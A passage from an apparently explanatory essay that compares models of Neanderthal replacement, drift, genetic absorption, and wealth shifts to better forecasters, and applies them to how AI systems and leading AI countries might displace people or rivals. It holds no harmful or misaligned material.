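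With these rates, the population was roughly stable. Degioanni and colleagues then lowered the fertility of the youngest mothers, aged 18 to 20, and kept the other rates the same. They ran each version 10,000 times and counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of the steady decline that would take a population from 35,000 to 5,000 in the time given.

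| Cut in young women's fertility | Probability of extinction | Approximate time to extinction | Equivalent decline per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | – | – |
| 2.7% | 0.53 | 10,000 years | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 6,000 years | 0.8% |
| 8% | 0.93 | 4,000 years | 1.2% |

The cuts reduce total births by even less than their percentages suggest, because at the model's fertility rates these young women have only about one in seven of all births. Lowering their fertility by 2.7% therefore removes about 0.4% of births. A population that was just replacing itself would then shrink by about 0.4% per generation, close to the 0.5% in the table.

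These declines are several times smaller than the advantages calculated from the log-odds law, mainly because the simulation requires a much smaller change. Falling from 35,000 to 5,000 is a sevenfold drop, whereas falling from 99% of the population to 1% is a 9,800-fold drop in the odds. Degioanni and colleagues regard 5,000 as a point of no return, but reaching it does not mean that modern humans have replaced the Neanderthals. The simulation includes no modern humans. If a constant 350 modern women had lived alongside the Neanderthals, Neanderthals would still have made up about 93% of the total when they crossed the threshold.

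The first row also calls for caution, because even with no cut in fertility the population fell below 5,000 in about a quarter of the runs. Random variation alone therefore accounts for a good share of the declines.

Degioanni and colleagues also found that lowering infant survival by 0.4% led to extinction in about 10,000 years, and lowering it by 1% did so in almost 6,000. Both results fit the arithmetic above. They also report that a 5% reduction caused extinction in 20 years, which is hard to believe. Adults in the model die at only 1% to 5% a year, so roughly half of them would still be alive after 20 years even if no infants had survived.

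In the simulation, a 10% cut in adult survival, meant to represent an epidemic or a war, wiped out the population very quickly. Degioanni and colleagues consider such catastrophes a poor explanation, partly because Neanderthals lived so far apart that disease and violence would have caused only local losses. The slow pace of the real disappearance therefore sets both an upper and a lower limit on the disadvantage, at least if it applied everywhere at once.

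Something must still have lowered the birth rate. Degioanni and colleagues suggest food shortage, since poorly fed women are less fertile, and note that either a worsening climate or competition with modern humans could have caused the shortage. Currie and Meneganzin object to treating demography as an alternative to those two causes. A change in climate or a stronger rival can end a population only by changing its births, deaths and movements, so finding that a small drop in births would be enough does not explain what caused the drop.

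### Competition at a moving border

Shultz and colleagues include both the rival population and its location in their model. They place 100 bands in a line, with 50 Neanderthal bands at one end and 50 modern ones at the other. In each time step, every band has a 1% chance of dying, and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place. Most deaths change nothing, because both neighbours are the same kind as the band that died. The two kinds compete only at the border, where the modern band wins each contest with a fixed probability.

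At a win rate of 50%, either side is equally likely to take over the whole line, but at 52%, modern humans almost always do. However, the border then moves so slowly that the takeover needs about 120,000 steps, or 1,200 times the average life of a band. If bands last 20 years, that is 24,000 years, longer than any of the estimates of the overlap. Shultz and colleagues' simulation at 55% took about 50,000 steps, or 10,000 years. Finishing in 5,000 years requires a win rate of about 60%.

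The takeover is slow because modern human bands far from the border have no Neanderthals nearby to displace. With competition confined to the border, it takes 500 band lifetimes. If the two contestants for each vacancy could come from anywhere in the line, a win rate of 55% would give modern humans a growth advantage of 10% per band lifetime, and they would go from half of the bands to 99% in 46 lifetimes.

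A large advantage can produce a slow replacement. Shultz and colleagues cite a genetic simulation in which Neanderthals left 63% as many descendants as modern humans. Under a different assumption about how harmful mutations work, the figure was 39%. At 63%, Neanderthals in a well-mixed Europe would have fallen from 99% of the population to 1% in about 20 generations, or 500 years. In the line-of-bands model, the same disadvantage gives modern humans a 61% win rate, and they take over in about 4,500 years, which fits the shorter estimates of how long the two groups overlapped.

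We therefore can't tell from the dates alone whether modern humans had an advantage of a few percent everywhere or a much larger one that mattered only where the two populations met. The 4.6% figure is best read as an average over the whole continent, which at any given time included many places with only one species. Shultz and colleagues' single line of bands is also a simplification, since modern humans could have entered Europe by several routes and competed along more than one border.

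### When culture supplies the advantage

The advantage in the previous models is fixed from the start. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) let it change with the populations. They add culture to the Lotka-Volterra equations, so a species' level of culture and its population size affect each other. Culture here includes toolmaking and the skills that let people hunt over a larger area. The two species can be equally intelligent and still start with different levels of culture.

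Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group of modern humans with a higher level of culture could displace a larger Neanderthal population if it had enough founders. According to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, the minimum number of founders is lower if their cultural advantage is bigger, or if culture changes slowly compared with population growth. The second condition makes sense if small groups tend to lose skills, because the founders then have to multiply before their culture declines to the level their numbers can support. The minimum also falls if a cultural lead makes a species a stronger competitor, since winning then widens the lead.

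A group with a constant growth advantage needs no minimum starting size, since a small start only delays the takeover. If the advantage depends on the group's size, however, a group that starts too small may lose it and never recover it. This could be one reason some early waves of modern humans left no descendants in Europe, although a few bad winters would explain that too.

Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, give Neanderthals and modern humans identical rates of reproduction, movement and learning. The two species differ only in how they start. In one example, each unit of land supports 20 people with simple skills or 50 with advanced ones, and advanced skills last only where the density stays above 26. The niche overlap is 0.5. Neanderthals start at a density of 20, too low for advanced skills, while modern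 humans start at 50 in a small area.

Modern humans then spread in two waves. The first is sparse and leaves both species living side by side with simple skills, at a density of about 13 each. The second is dense and skilled. Where it arrives, 50 modern humans crowd the Neanderthals as much as 25 more Neanderthals would. The land can support only 20 Neanderthals, so they die out. If the species had swapped starting positions, the Neanderthals would have replaced the modern humans in the same way.

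The two waves could explain how thousands of years of coexistence ended in complete replacement. Kumata and colleagues also found that a sufficiently narrow strip of habitable land blocks the second wave but not the first. A region beyond such a strip could keep a mixed population for a very long time, even if only the shape of the land protected the Neanderthals.

The advantage in this model is large, since advanced skills raise the carrying capacity by a factor of 2.5, and it persists because Neanderthals never learn those skills. Copying would have reduced the lead, and Neanderthals may have been able to copy. Currie and Meneganzin point to ornaments and signs of symbolic behaviour at Neanderthal sites that are older than the arrival of modern humans in Europe. They also think the two groups may have exchanged culture as well as genes. If so, a model of the replacement has to explain why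 the exchange didn't close the gap.

### Whether modern humans had an advantage at all

Flores assumed a lower death rate for modern humans, and Gilpin and colleagues assumed a higher level of culture. Because these differences were assumptions, the models can show that they would have been enough, but not that they existed.

A simulation that compares several explanations provides better evidence. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes how the climate scientist Axel Timmermann used one to compare abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition. In the simulation, only competition could account for the rapid disappearance of the Neanderthals between about 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. However, this result depends on how well the simulation represents each cause, and climate and competition are not strict alternatives. Sánchez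 Goñi recounts a proposal that rapid warming about 38,000 years ago spread forest across Spain and Portugal and left the two species competing for the same niches. Shultz and colleagues would count climate change that hurt Neanderthals more than modern humans as a growth advantage for modern humans.

WashU's *Longevity unlikely to have aided early modern humans* reports that the anthropologist Erik Trinkaus compared the ages at death of adult skeletons from the two species. The proportions who died between 20 and 40 and after 40 were about the same in both species, which Trinkaus took as a sign of similar adult mortality. This is evidence against a large difference in adult death rates, such as the two percentage points a year in the most drastic reading of Zubrow's figure.

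The ages at which adults died provide almost no evidence about a small advantage. If 3% of adults died each year, about 55% of those who reached 20 would live to 40. Lowering the death rate by 0.18 percentage points, enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals in 5,000 years, would raise that to 57%. Detecting this difference would take thousands of skeletons of each species. The advantage could also have come from more births or better survival of young children, which the ages of dead adults don't measure.

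An advantage large enough to explain the replacement could therefore be too small to detect in the archaeological record, so failing to find one is weak evidence against it. But the replacement may not have required any advantage. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) argues that Neanderthals could have died out even if their traits had been identical to those of modern humans, because their populations were small and therefore vulnerable to inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) presents a model that includes modern humans but gives them no competitive advantage, and one of the two species still disappears.

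## How replacement can happen without any advantage

Shares can also change by chance alone, which biologists call drift. Imagine a village of ten families, five named Smith and five named Jones. In each generation some families happen to have no sons and others have several, so the share of families with each name changes at random. Eventually one name disappears, and it never comes back because nobody is left to pass it on. The village ends up with a single surname even though neither name helped anyone have children.

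When neither type has an advantage, a type's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share of the population, because each individual is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually make up the whole population. A single newcomer in a population of N therefore has a 1/N chance.

Drift is much stronger in small populations. If each member of a new generation inherits its type from a random parent, a type that makes up half of a population of 100 typically gains or loses about five percentage points per generation. In a population of a million, it gains or loses about 0.05 points. Charlesworth (2022) recounts in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* that the statistician Ronald Fisher considered drift negligible because he believed most species numbered in the millions. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate of only 5,000 to 70,000 for the whole Neanderthal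 population.

### Why most newcomers with an advantage disappear

Chance can also eliminate a type that has an advantage. Fisher considered a single carrier of a new type in a population of constant size. On average the carrier leaves 1 + s surviving offspring, where s is its growth advantage per generation, but the actual number varies. Even with a 10% advantage, the carrier has a 33% chance of leaving no surviving offspring, and any descendants face similar risks while they are rare.

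Let p be the chance that the carrier's line survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, this happens with probability e^(−(1 + s) × p), so:

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s) × p)

When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s, which the biologist J.B.S. Haldane found by extending Fisher's work. A newcomer with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of lasting, and one with a 10% advantage still disappears about 80% of the time. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule as 2s divided by the variance in offspring numbers. If a few individuals leave many offspring and most leave none, the variance is high and newcomers are even less likely to last.

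Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the standard formula for populations of any size. In its simplest form, the chance that a single copy takes over a population of N is:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2 × N × s))

| Newcomer's advantage per generation | Chance of taking over a population of 100 | Chance of taking over a population of 10,000 |
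|---|---|---|
| −1% | 0.3% | practically 0% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% | 18% |

In the smaller population, an advantage of 0.1% barely raises a type's chance of taking over above what luck alone would give it, and a type with a 1% disadvantage still takes over occasionally. As a rule of thumb, chance dominates when the advantage is well below 1 / (2 × N), where N is the population size.

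The formula assumes a constant population size. Joshi and colleagues found that a new type can be much more likely to take over if its spread enlarges the whole population, for example by releasing a nutrient that everyone can use. In a population of 100 that would grow steadily to 10,000 as the new type took over, a single copy with a 0.1% advantage has about a 3.7% chance of taking over, compared with 1.1% if the population stayed at 100.

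Repeated attempts raise the chance of survival even more. Suppose modern humans had an advantage of 4.6% per generation, the figure implied by a 5,000-year replacement. A single newcomer's line would have had about a 9% chance of surviving, but with 25 independent newcomers, the chance that at least one line survived would have been about 90%. Some early groups of modern humans left no descendants in later Europe, as we should expect even if they had an advantage.

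### Random replacement with one-way migration

In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman apply drift to whole bands. Europe, which in their model includes the eastern Mediterranean coast, has a fixed number of territories with one band in each. All the bands are Neanderthal at first. At every step, a random band dies out and a copy of another band takes its territory, regardless of the species of either band. In the main version, there is also a 10% chance at each step that a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and becomes one more candidate for the vacant territory. If it doesn't get the territory, it dies out.

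A single modern band arriving in Europe would almost always die out, but others keep arriving. Once the Neanderthals die out, none can return, because there are none anywhere else. Neanderthal extinction is the only state the process can't leave, so the process is certain to end there, however rare migration is.

With N territories, an arriving band has roughly a 1/N chance of getting the vacancy, and its descendants then have a 1/N chance of taking over Europe. Replacement therefore takes about N² arrivals on average, or 10,000 for 100 territories. In Kolodny and Feldman's simulations, the number of steps until replacement also grew with the square of the number of bands. But each step is one band's death, so more steps happen per year when there are more bands. Doubling the number of bands quadruples the years until replacement if the number of arrivals per year stays the same, but only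 doubles them if arrivals double too.

Most of this time passes with few or no modern humans in Europe, so Kolodny and Feldman tested the model using only the period in which both species held at least 10% of the territories. They compared this period with an overlap of 12,000 years in the archaeological record. They reject the neutral model if the real replacement was as fast as the fastest 5% of simulated replacements. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject it only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

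Kolodny and Feldman consider a rate as low as once every 500 years extreme. But that is 5% per generation, which is within the 2% to 30% range they cite for traditional societies, mostly settled farmers in much larger groups. The threshold is also sensitive to the other inputs. With an overlap of 5,000 years instead of 12,000, the model fails if territories changed hands less than about once every 200 years. A population of 70,000 in bands of 50 would make 1,400 bands, and extending the model's scaling to that number puts the threshold at about once every 35 years. Kolodny and Feldman get a more favourable result for 70,000 people by assuming groups of 1,000.

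Neutral replacement is even slower when there are many bands and only neighbouring bands can fill a vacancy. In a version of the model with this restriction, a typical territory changed hands 28 times during the replacement if Europe had 100 bands, and 694 times if it had 500. To fit 694 changes into 12,000 years, each territory would need a new band every 17 years.

If migration runs in both directions, either species can win, but the one with the larger home population is disproportionately likely to. When bands on both continents are equally likely to send out migrants, its odds are roughly the square of the population ratio, so a species with three times the population wins about nine times as often as the other. When Africa has ten times as many bands as Europe, the two species have equal chances only if a European band is 100 times as likely to send out migrants as an African one.

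Kolodny and Feldman argue that chance would have outweighed a small advantage on either side, without claiming that the two species were equally capable. They put the limit at an advantage of about 0.01% for the whole population and perhaps 0.1% to 1% where small groups met. The 4.6% advantage per generation implied by a 5,000-year replacement is well above those limits, so if modern humans had such an advantage, the replacement wasn't close to neutral.

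Shultz and colleagues compared drift and fitness explanations by their starting conditions, reliability, speed and path, and found that the evidence fits a fitness advantage far better. The path of the replacement could provide the clearest test, because under drift modern humans could have reached a substantial share of the population and then fallen back, which is very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. But the archaeological record is so sparse that such a reversal could go undetected, and a neutral takeover often looks like a steady rise in its final phase.

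### Dying out without a rival

In Kolodny and Feldman's model, Neanderthals and modern humans still compete for the same territories. Vaesen and colleagues left modern humans out of their model and simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 for 10,000 years, using birth and death rates based on recent hunter-gatherers. They ran each version ten times.

In the simulations, inbreeding alone was not enough to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. When populations carried as many harmful mutations as modern humans do, only populations of 50 were at risk. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of that size, every band would have had to die out, and a single population of 50 did so in as few as one run in ten.

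Difficulty in finding mates had a much larger effect. In the model, the fraction of women who give birth each year is:

33% × N / (N + A)

Here N is the population size and A measures how much harder it is to find a partner when numbers are low. When N is very large, women give birth every three years on average, and the population grows by 0.8% a year, or about 22% per generation. In a population of 1,000, an A of about 300 lengthens the interval to four years. This reduces births by a quarter, so the population shrinks. As N falls, the interval lengthens further and the decline speeds up. All ten runs that started at a four-year interval ended in extinction. At 3.6 years, at least one run did, and random variation in births, deaths and sex ratios determined which runs went extinct.

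Vaesen and colleagues point out that these intervals are normal for living hunter-gatherers, whose intervals range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. This shows that the required change is modest, but not that it happened. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans, and peoples who manage with long intervals today presumably lose fewer children.

Recent DNA evidence also counts against inbreeding as the main cause, at least in one region. Day (2026) reports in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* that DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago shows almost no mating between close relatives, even first cousins. But Kuta (2026) reports in *What Killed the Neanderthals?* that most Neanderthals from the last 20,000 years of the species belonged to one lineage and had very similar DNA. Both findings can be true, since a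 population descended from a few ancestors can still avoid mating between cousins. We can't infer from either finding how hard it was to find a mate.

Modern humans could have worsened the Neanderthals' situation without competing for anything. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that bands of modern humans settling between Neanderthal bands would have cut the links among them, leaving each Neanderthal group smaller and more vulnerable to bad luck. In a newer set of simulations, climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming populations grew large, according to Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026).

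### Elimination and absorption

A group can end by elimination, when all its lines die out, or by absorption, when its members' descendants live on in a merged population.

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, show how absorption could work with no advantage on either side. At regular intervals, a few modern humans join the Neanderthal tribes and take the place of an equal number of breeding adults. Everyone then interbreeds and has the same expected number of children. If the newcomers make up a fraction c of the breeding population each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after j rounds is:

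(1 − c)^j

If modern humans arrive every 100 years and make up 2% of the population each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool halves about every 3,400 years. After 26,000 years it is 0.5%, and 99% of people carry only the modern version of any given gene. In Amadei and colleagues' model, completing the replacement in 10,000 to 30,000 years requires 0.8% to 8% newcomers in each round of arrivals, with rounds 50 to 150 years apart.

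The main evidence against this explanation is the DNA of late Neanderthals, which should have been largely modern by 40,000 years ago if absorption had been steady. But a Neanderthal from about that time, found at Vindija in Croatia, had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than a Siberian Neanderthal who lived 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues reply that gene flow was uneven and that the last recognisable Neanderthals came from isolated communities. That is possible, but then something else must have ended those communities. The proposed timescale for absorption is also longer than most estimates of how long the two groups overlapped in Europe.

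Absorption may have played only a small part in Europe, but in the model a steady inflow can displace a population by itself. The table compares a 2% inflow per round with a 2% growth advantage per round, both starting from a 1% share.

| Rounds | Newcomers' share with a 2% inflow and no advantage | Newcomers' share with a 2% advantage and no inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2.7% |
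| 100 | 87% | 7% |
| 200 | 98% | 36% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 80% |

A falling share therefore does not prove that the other side is more capable. The shape of the curve helps somewhat to tell the two causes apart. With an inflow, the other side's share grows fastest at the start, when there are the most residents to replace, whereas with a growth advantage it grows fastest when the two sides have equal shares. Near the end the curves look alike, because in both cases the residents' share shrinks by about 2% per round.

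*A Malthusian Model of Hybridization in Human Evolution* (Chu, 2025) adds a case in which both original populations disappear. In the model, Neanderthals, early modern humans and their mixed descendants live off the same land, and their birth rates fall as it fills up. Each group has a "Malthusian potential", which is higher if its members find more food, want more children or can raise them with fewer resources. In every generation, a fraction σ of each original group interbreeds, and the children count as hybrids.

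An original group therefore keeps only 1 − σ of its potential growth. Only hybrids survive if their potential is greater than (1 − σ) times that of each original group, which is always true when all the potentials are equal. In that case, if σ is 1% and the total population is steady, each original group shrinks by 1% per generation, and only 1% of it is left after about 460 generations, or 11,500 years. If early modern humans have enough extra potential to make up for their losses to interbreeding, they survive alongside the hybrids, and only the Neanderthals vanish. Chu thinks it more likely that only hybrids survived, since even people in Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

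Part of this result comes from the definitions. A hybrid's children are always hybrids, however little Neanderthal ancestry they have, so a family line can enter that group but never leave it. This one-way movement determines the outcome, as it does in Kolodny and Feldman's model. Yet when potentials are equal, nobody has fewer children than anybody else, and nobody's line is at a disadvantage. We could call this the extinction of two populations or their merger, depending on whether we count categories or descendants.

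### Whether these models really remove the advantage

Currie and Meneganzin object to treating demography as a separate cause, because demographic differences can have causes of their own. They compare it to treating crowding as an alternative to urbanisation when explaining the spread of the Black Death. Crowding did matter, but people were crowded because they lived in cities. The same objection applies to these models. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, modern humans have a larger supply of migrants because Africa supports more bands, which is a fact about the environment. Vaesen and colleagues start with small Neanderthal populations, but the climate or the Neanderthals' way of life may have kept those populations small.

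They also reject Kolodny and Feldman's claim that the neutral model is more parsimonious and "should a priori be preferred". In an experiment, researchers must first rule out a null hypothesis because random noise could have produced their result. A neutral model of the Neanderthals, however, makes its own claims about causes, and an explanation based only on climate could be just as simple.

Small numbers don't make extinction inevitable. Mountain gorillas have survived for thousands of generations in small populations with low genetic diversity, as Neanderthals did until modern humans arrived. That timing could mean that a way of life that had worked for hundreds of thousands of years stopped working once there was a competitor. Still, Currie and Meneganzin accept pure bad luck as a cause separate from environment and competition.

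Their objection is convincing about what caused the extinction, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of inflow. A population can have a larger source of migrants even if its members are no more capable than their rivals. Modern humans may have had this kind of advantage, and measuring their tools or brains wouldn't reveal it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best for the inflow. Developers keep releasing new AI systems regardless of what happened to earlier ones, so people get little lasting protection when the first systems to attempt a task fail.

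Suppose that each year 2% of the tasks people still do pass to AI systems, and none return. People would still do half of the tasks after 34 years and 10% after 114, even if the AI systems were no better at them. But if 1% of the AI systems' tasks also returned to people each year, people's share would settle at one third. Complete displacement is certain only if tasks can't return to people. The Neanderthals could not come back once they were extinct, but people can take back a task as long as someone still knows how to do it and has the authority to reclaim it.

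Drift is a poor model of competition between people and AI. There are billions of people, so individual good and bad luck largely averages out. Later AI systems also tend to be more capable, because developers design them to be useful and learn from the ones that fail, whereas every arriving band in Kolodny and Feldman's model is the same. Luck matters more when there are few competitors. If five equally good developers competed for one market, chance could decide which of them survived.

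Fast copying removes much of the danger that new types face while they are rare. A single copy with a 1% advantage has about a 98% chance of dying out, but a company can launch a system with thousands of copies. If 1,000 copies survived or died out independently, the chance of losing them all would be less than one in a hundred million. In practice they aren't independent, because a serious flaw or a decision by the owner can remove every copy.

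AI systems also differ from the modern humans who entered Europe in having owners. Companies can withdraw an AI system and governments can restrict new ones, at least while the systems remain under their control, whereas no one could have recalled those humans or stopped more from coming. The owners also collect what the systems earn, so as AI does a larger share of the work, some people may be displacing others.

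Finally, people and AI systems can't have children together, so genetic absorption has no direct counterpart. The closest thing to it is people starting to use AI. Each person who does so moves from the unaided population to the AI-augmented one, and may never go back. Unaided people could then disappear as a category, like the original groups in Chu's model, without anyone losing income or power.

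## How wealth shifts to investors, firms and countries that grow faster

An investor's wealth grows at the rate of return minus the fraction of that wealth the investor spends. If two people own the same investments, the one who spends a smaller fraction will therefore grow richer relative to the other. Suppose both earn 5% a year, but one spends 4% of her wealth each year and the other spends 1% of his. Her wealth grows by 1% a year and his by 4%. If they start out equally rich, this growth advantage of about 3% a year will give him 95% of their combined wealth in about a century.

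Thrift can also beat skill. An investor who earns 6% and spends 3% loses share to one who earns 4% and reinvests it all.

Many people now pay for food and housing out of wages, so their savings can grow at the full rate of return. If AI drove wages down, they would have to live off their capital instead. A household with $1 million that spends $40,000 a year uses up 4% of its wealth, while someone with $1 billion who spends $5 million uses up 0.5%. If both earned the same return, the richer person's wealth would grow 3.5 percentage points a year faster. A company that pays no dividends can reinvest all its profits, and an AI system acting for itself could do the same after paying for its electricity and hardware.

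Economists have long argued that reinvestment favours efficient firms, because the most profitable firms have the most to put back into the business. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe two problems with this argument. Firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends never let their reserves rise above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt any of them. Prices also change as capital moves between firms, so a method that was the most profitable when few firms used it may not remain the most profitable. Inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. A company that gains market share by using AI could run into either problem, so early profits don't prove that its advantage will persist.

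### How money moves to the better forecaster

Some traders in financial markets also earn more than others because they predict better. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips about a chance event over a communication line. At fair odds, the fastest rate at which the gambler's capital can grow equals the rate at which the line transmits information.

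Kelly's gambler faces given odds, whereas traders in a market set the odds by betting against each other. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) analyse such a market in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. One of several events occurs in each period, and each event has an asset that pays out only if that event occurs. Traders put all their wealth into these assets, and those who hold the asset that pays out divide the pot in proportion to their stakes in it. A trader who wants her wealth to grow fastest in the long run should split it according to her beliefs, putting 60% on an event she thinks has a 60% chance.

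All traders pay the same price for an asset, so the price cancels out when we compare any two of them. What remains is how far each trader's beliefs are from the truth, which a quantity called relative entropy measures:

relative entropy = sum over all events of true probability × ln(true probability / believed probability)

It is zero when the beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. The average growth advantage of one trader over another is the difference between the two:

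growth advantage per bet = rival's relative entropy − own relative entropy

Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on an event that has a 60% chance of occurring each time. One trader believes the chance is 60%, and her rival believes it is 55%. Each time the event occurs, her wealth rises by 9% relative to his (0.60 / 0.55), and each time it doesn't, her relative wealth falls by 11% (0.40 / 0.45). The gains are frequent enough to outweigh the losses, and the logarithm of her wealth relative to his rises by about 0.0051 per bet on average. If she starts with 1% of their combined wealth, she can expect to have half after about 900 bets.

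| Rival's belief when the truth is 60% | Growth advantage per bet | Bets needed to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.0002 | about 22,000 |
| 55% | 0.0051 | about 900 |
| 50% | 0.0201 | about 230 |
| 40% | 0.0811 | about 57 |

Perfect forecasts give little advantage over rivals who are already nearly right. For small errors, the advantage is close to the square of the rival's error divided by 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the true probability. Doubling the error therefore roughly quadruples the advantage, the same squared relationship as in Lo and Zhao's comparison of learning lineages.

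The time needed to make 900 bets depends on how often the traders can bet. At one bet per trading day, it is less than four years. A trading algorithm that found ten separate bets of this quality every day would need about 90 days, and a person who makes one big investment decision a year would need 900 years. Luck can also outweigh the better forecaster's advantage for a long time. The better forecaster still has about a 31% chance of having lost share after 100 bets, and about a 6% chance after 900.

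Traders can gain wealth with wrong estimates if their estimates are closer to the truth than those of other traders. For example, a trader who puts the probability of an event at 55% tends to take money from one who puts it at 70% if the true probability is 50%. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about competing firms in 1950, writing that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

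Traders can also learn from experience, which makes the advantage fade. Easley and colleagues show that a learner survives only if her total shortfall in log wealth, compared with each rival, stays below some fixed limit. A trader who starts with a short list of possible probabilities, one of them correct, learns fast enough to keep her total shortfall finite. A trader who considers every possible probability also keeps improving, but her shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of bets. Between the 100th bet and the 10,000th, her wealth falls about tenfold relative to her rival's, even though by then her beliefs are almost exactly right.

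The faster learner can lose her advantage, however. If the true probability is not among those she considers, she settles on the closest wrong one and loses the same amount on average at every bet, until she disappears from the market. Small errors in how she updates her beliefs have the same effect if they never stop. An AI trader with a precise model of the market could therefore outperform more cautious rivals for years and then lose to them after conditions change.

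### When better forecasts are not enough

Spending can outweigh an advantage of 0.0051 per bet. If the better forecaster spends 1% of her wealth after every bet and her rival spends nothing, her share of their total wealth shrinks about as fast as it would otherwise have grown.

How traders divide their money also matters. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes an earlier result by Blume and Easley for traders who all save at the same rate. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth, but if nobody follows that rule, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. A good forecaster who bets too much or too little on her forecasts can lose to a worse one.

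The case for accuracy is stronger if traders choose their own saving and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. Traders then give up wealth in futures they consider impossible in exchange for more in futures they expect. According to *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), only patience and beliefs determine who survives in such markets. Among equally patient traders, those who learn the truth outlast those who don't.

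Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy insurance against every event or trade shares in every private company. In such markets, accurate traders can lose wealth to optimists who save more. If optimists push up the price of an asset, accurate traders may correctly judge that it is a poor investment and spend more now, while the optimists keep saving and end up with the wealth. Tarek Coury found that a range of beliefs, including some wrong ones, can survive in incomplete markets however patient the traders are.

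Death also slows the shift of wealth to more accurate investors. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people keep entering the market, and the accurate ones die before their better beliefs have made them rich. The rich people who set prices are those who were right in the past. Death would slow this shift less if funds, companies or AI systems did most of the investing, because they can follow the same strategy for much longer than a human lifetime.

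Ordinary savers have a simpler defence, which is to hold an index fund. In the market that Easley and colleagues describe, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the fraction she put on the winning asset divided by that asset's price. If she spreads her money in proportion to prices, as an index fund does, that fraction always equals the price and her share of total wealth never changes. Better forecasters can take money only from people who bet against the market price. People could know much less than AI traders and still keep their share, provided they save as much as everyone else and the fund can buy everything worth owning. An index fund would miss the fastest-growing AI companies if they stayed private.

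In these models, the better forecaster's wealth keeps growing faster than its rivals' wealth until the rivals learn or stop betting. When an AI system makes the forecasts for a client, the profits from the trades go to the client and the system's supplier, not to the system itself. How the client and supplier split the profits depends on how many suppliers compete.

### Two ways for a country to outgrow the rest

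Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought gives two arguments that the country leading in AI could outgrow all the others. One is that growth could keep accelerating, with larger economies growing faster. The other is that the leader could claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially solar energy in space.

In the first argument, the leader's only advantage is a head start. In the earlier example, the leader has 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rival bloc has 40% and grows at 4%. Under the essay's equation, the rival reaches the leader's present size after 8.3 years and is then growing at 6%, as the leader is now. It follows the same path as the leader, 8.3 years behind. If growth stopped at some technological limit, the rival would eventually reach that limit too and catch up.

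A leading country could make its lead permanent by claiming new resources. Forethought gives the example of a leader that takes over the solar system's resources while it produces 90% of world output. Other countries could later copy all its technology, but they would still lack the energy and materials to match it. If every country claimed resources in proportion to its output, their shares would stay the same. The leader's share would grow only if being first let it claim a disproportionate amount, so that a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources. Forethought leaves open whether being first in space would bring that advantage.

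Countries that trade with each other grow like a single economy, so the first argument works only for a leader that produces more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Multiplying the US share itself by eight would exceed total world output, so the comparison makes sense only if the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%. A bloc of the United States and its allies would start from a stronger position because it already produces more than half of world output.

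Such a leader would still depend on foreign suppliers, because no country can make advanced chips on its own. In the essay's scenario, trade ends suddenly and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, so it could still outgrow the others, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader would lose a lot of output for a future gain, but just threatening to end trade might win it better terms of trade.

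Members of a winning bloc would also have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may choose not to form a bloc at all. Forethought doubts that this would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country, whose government can prevent parts of it from splitting off.

### Whether copying could keep up

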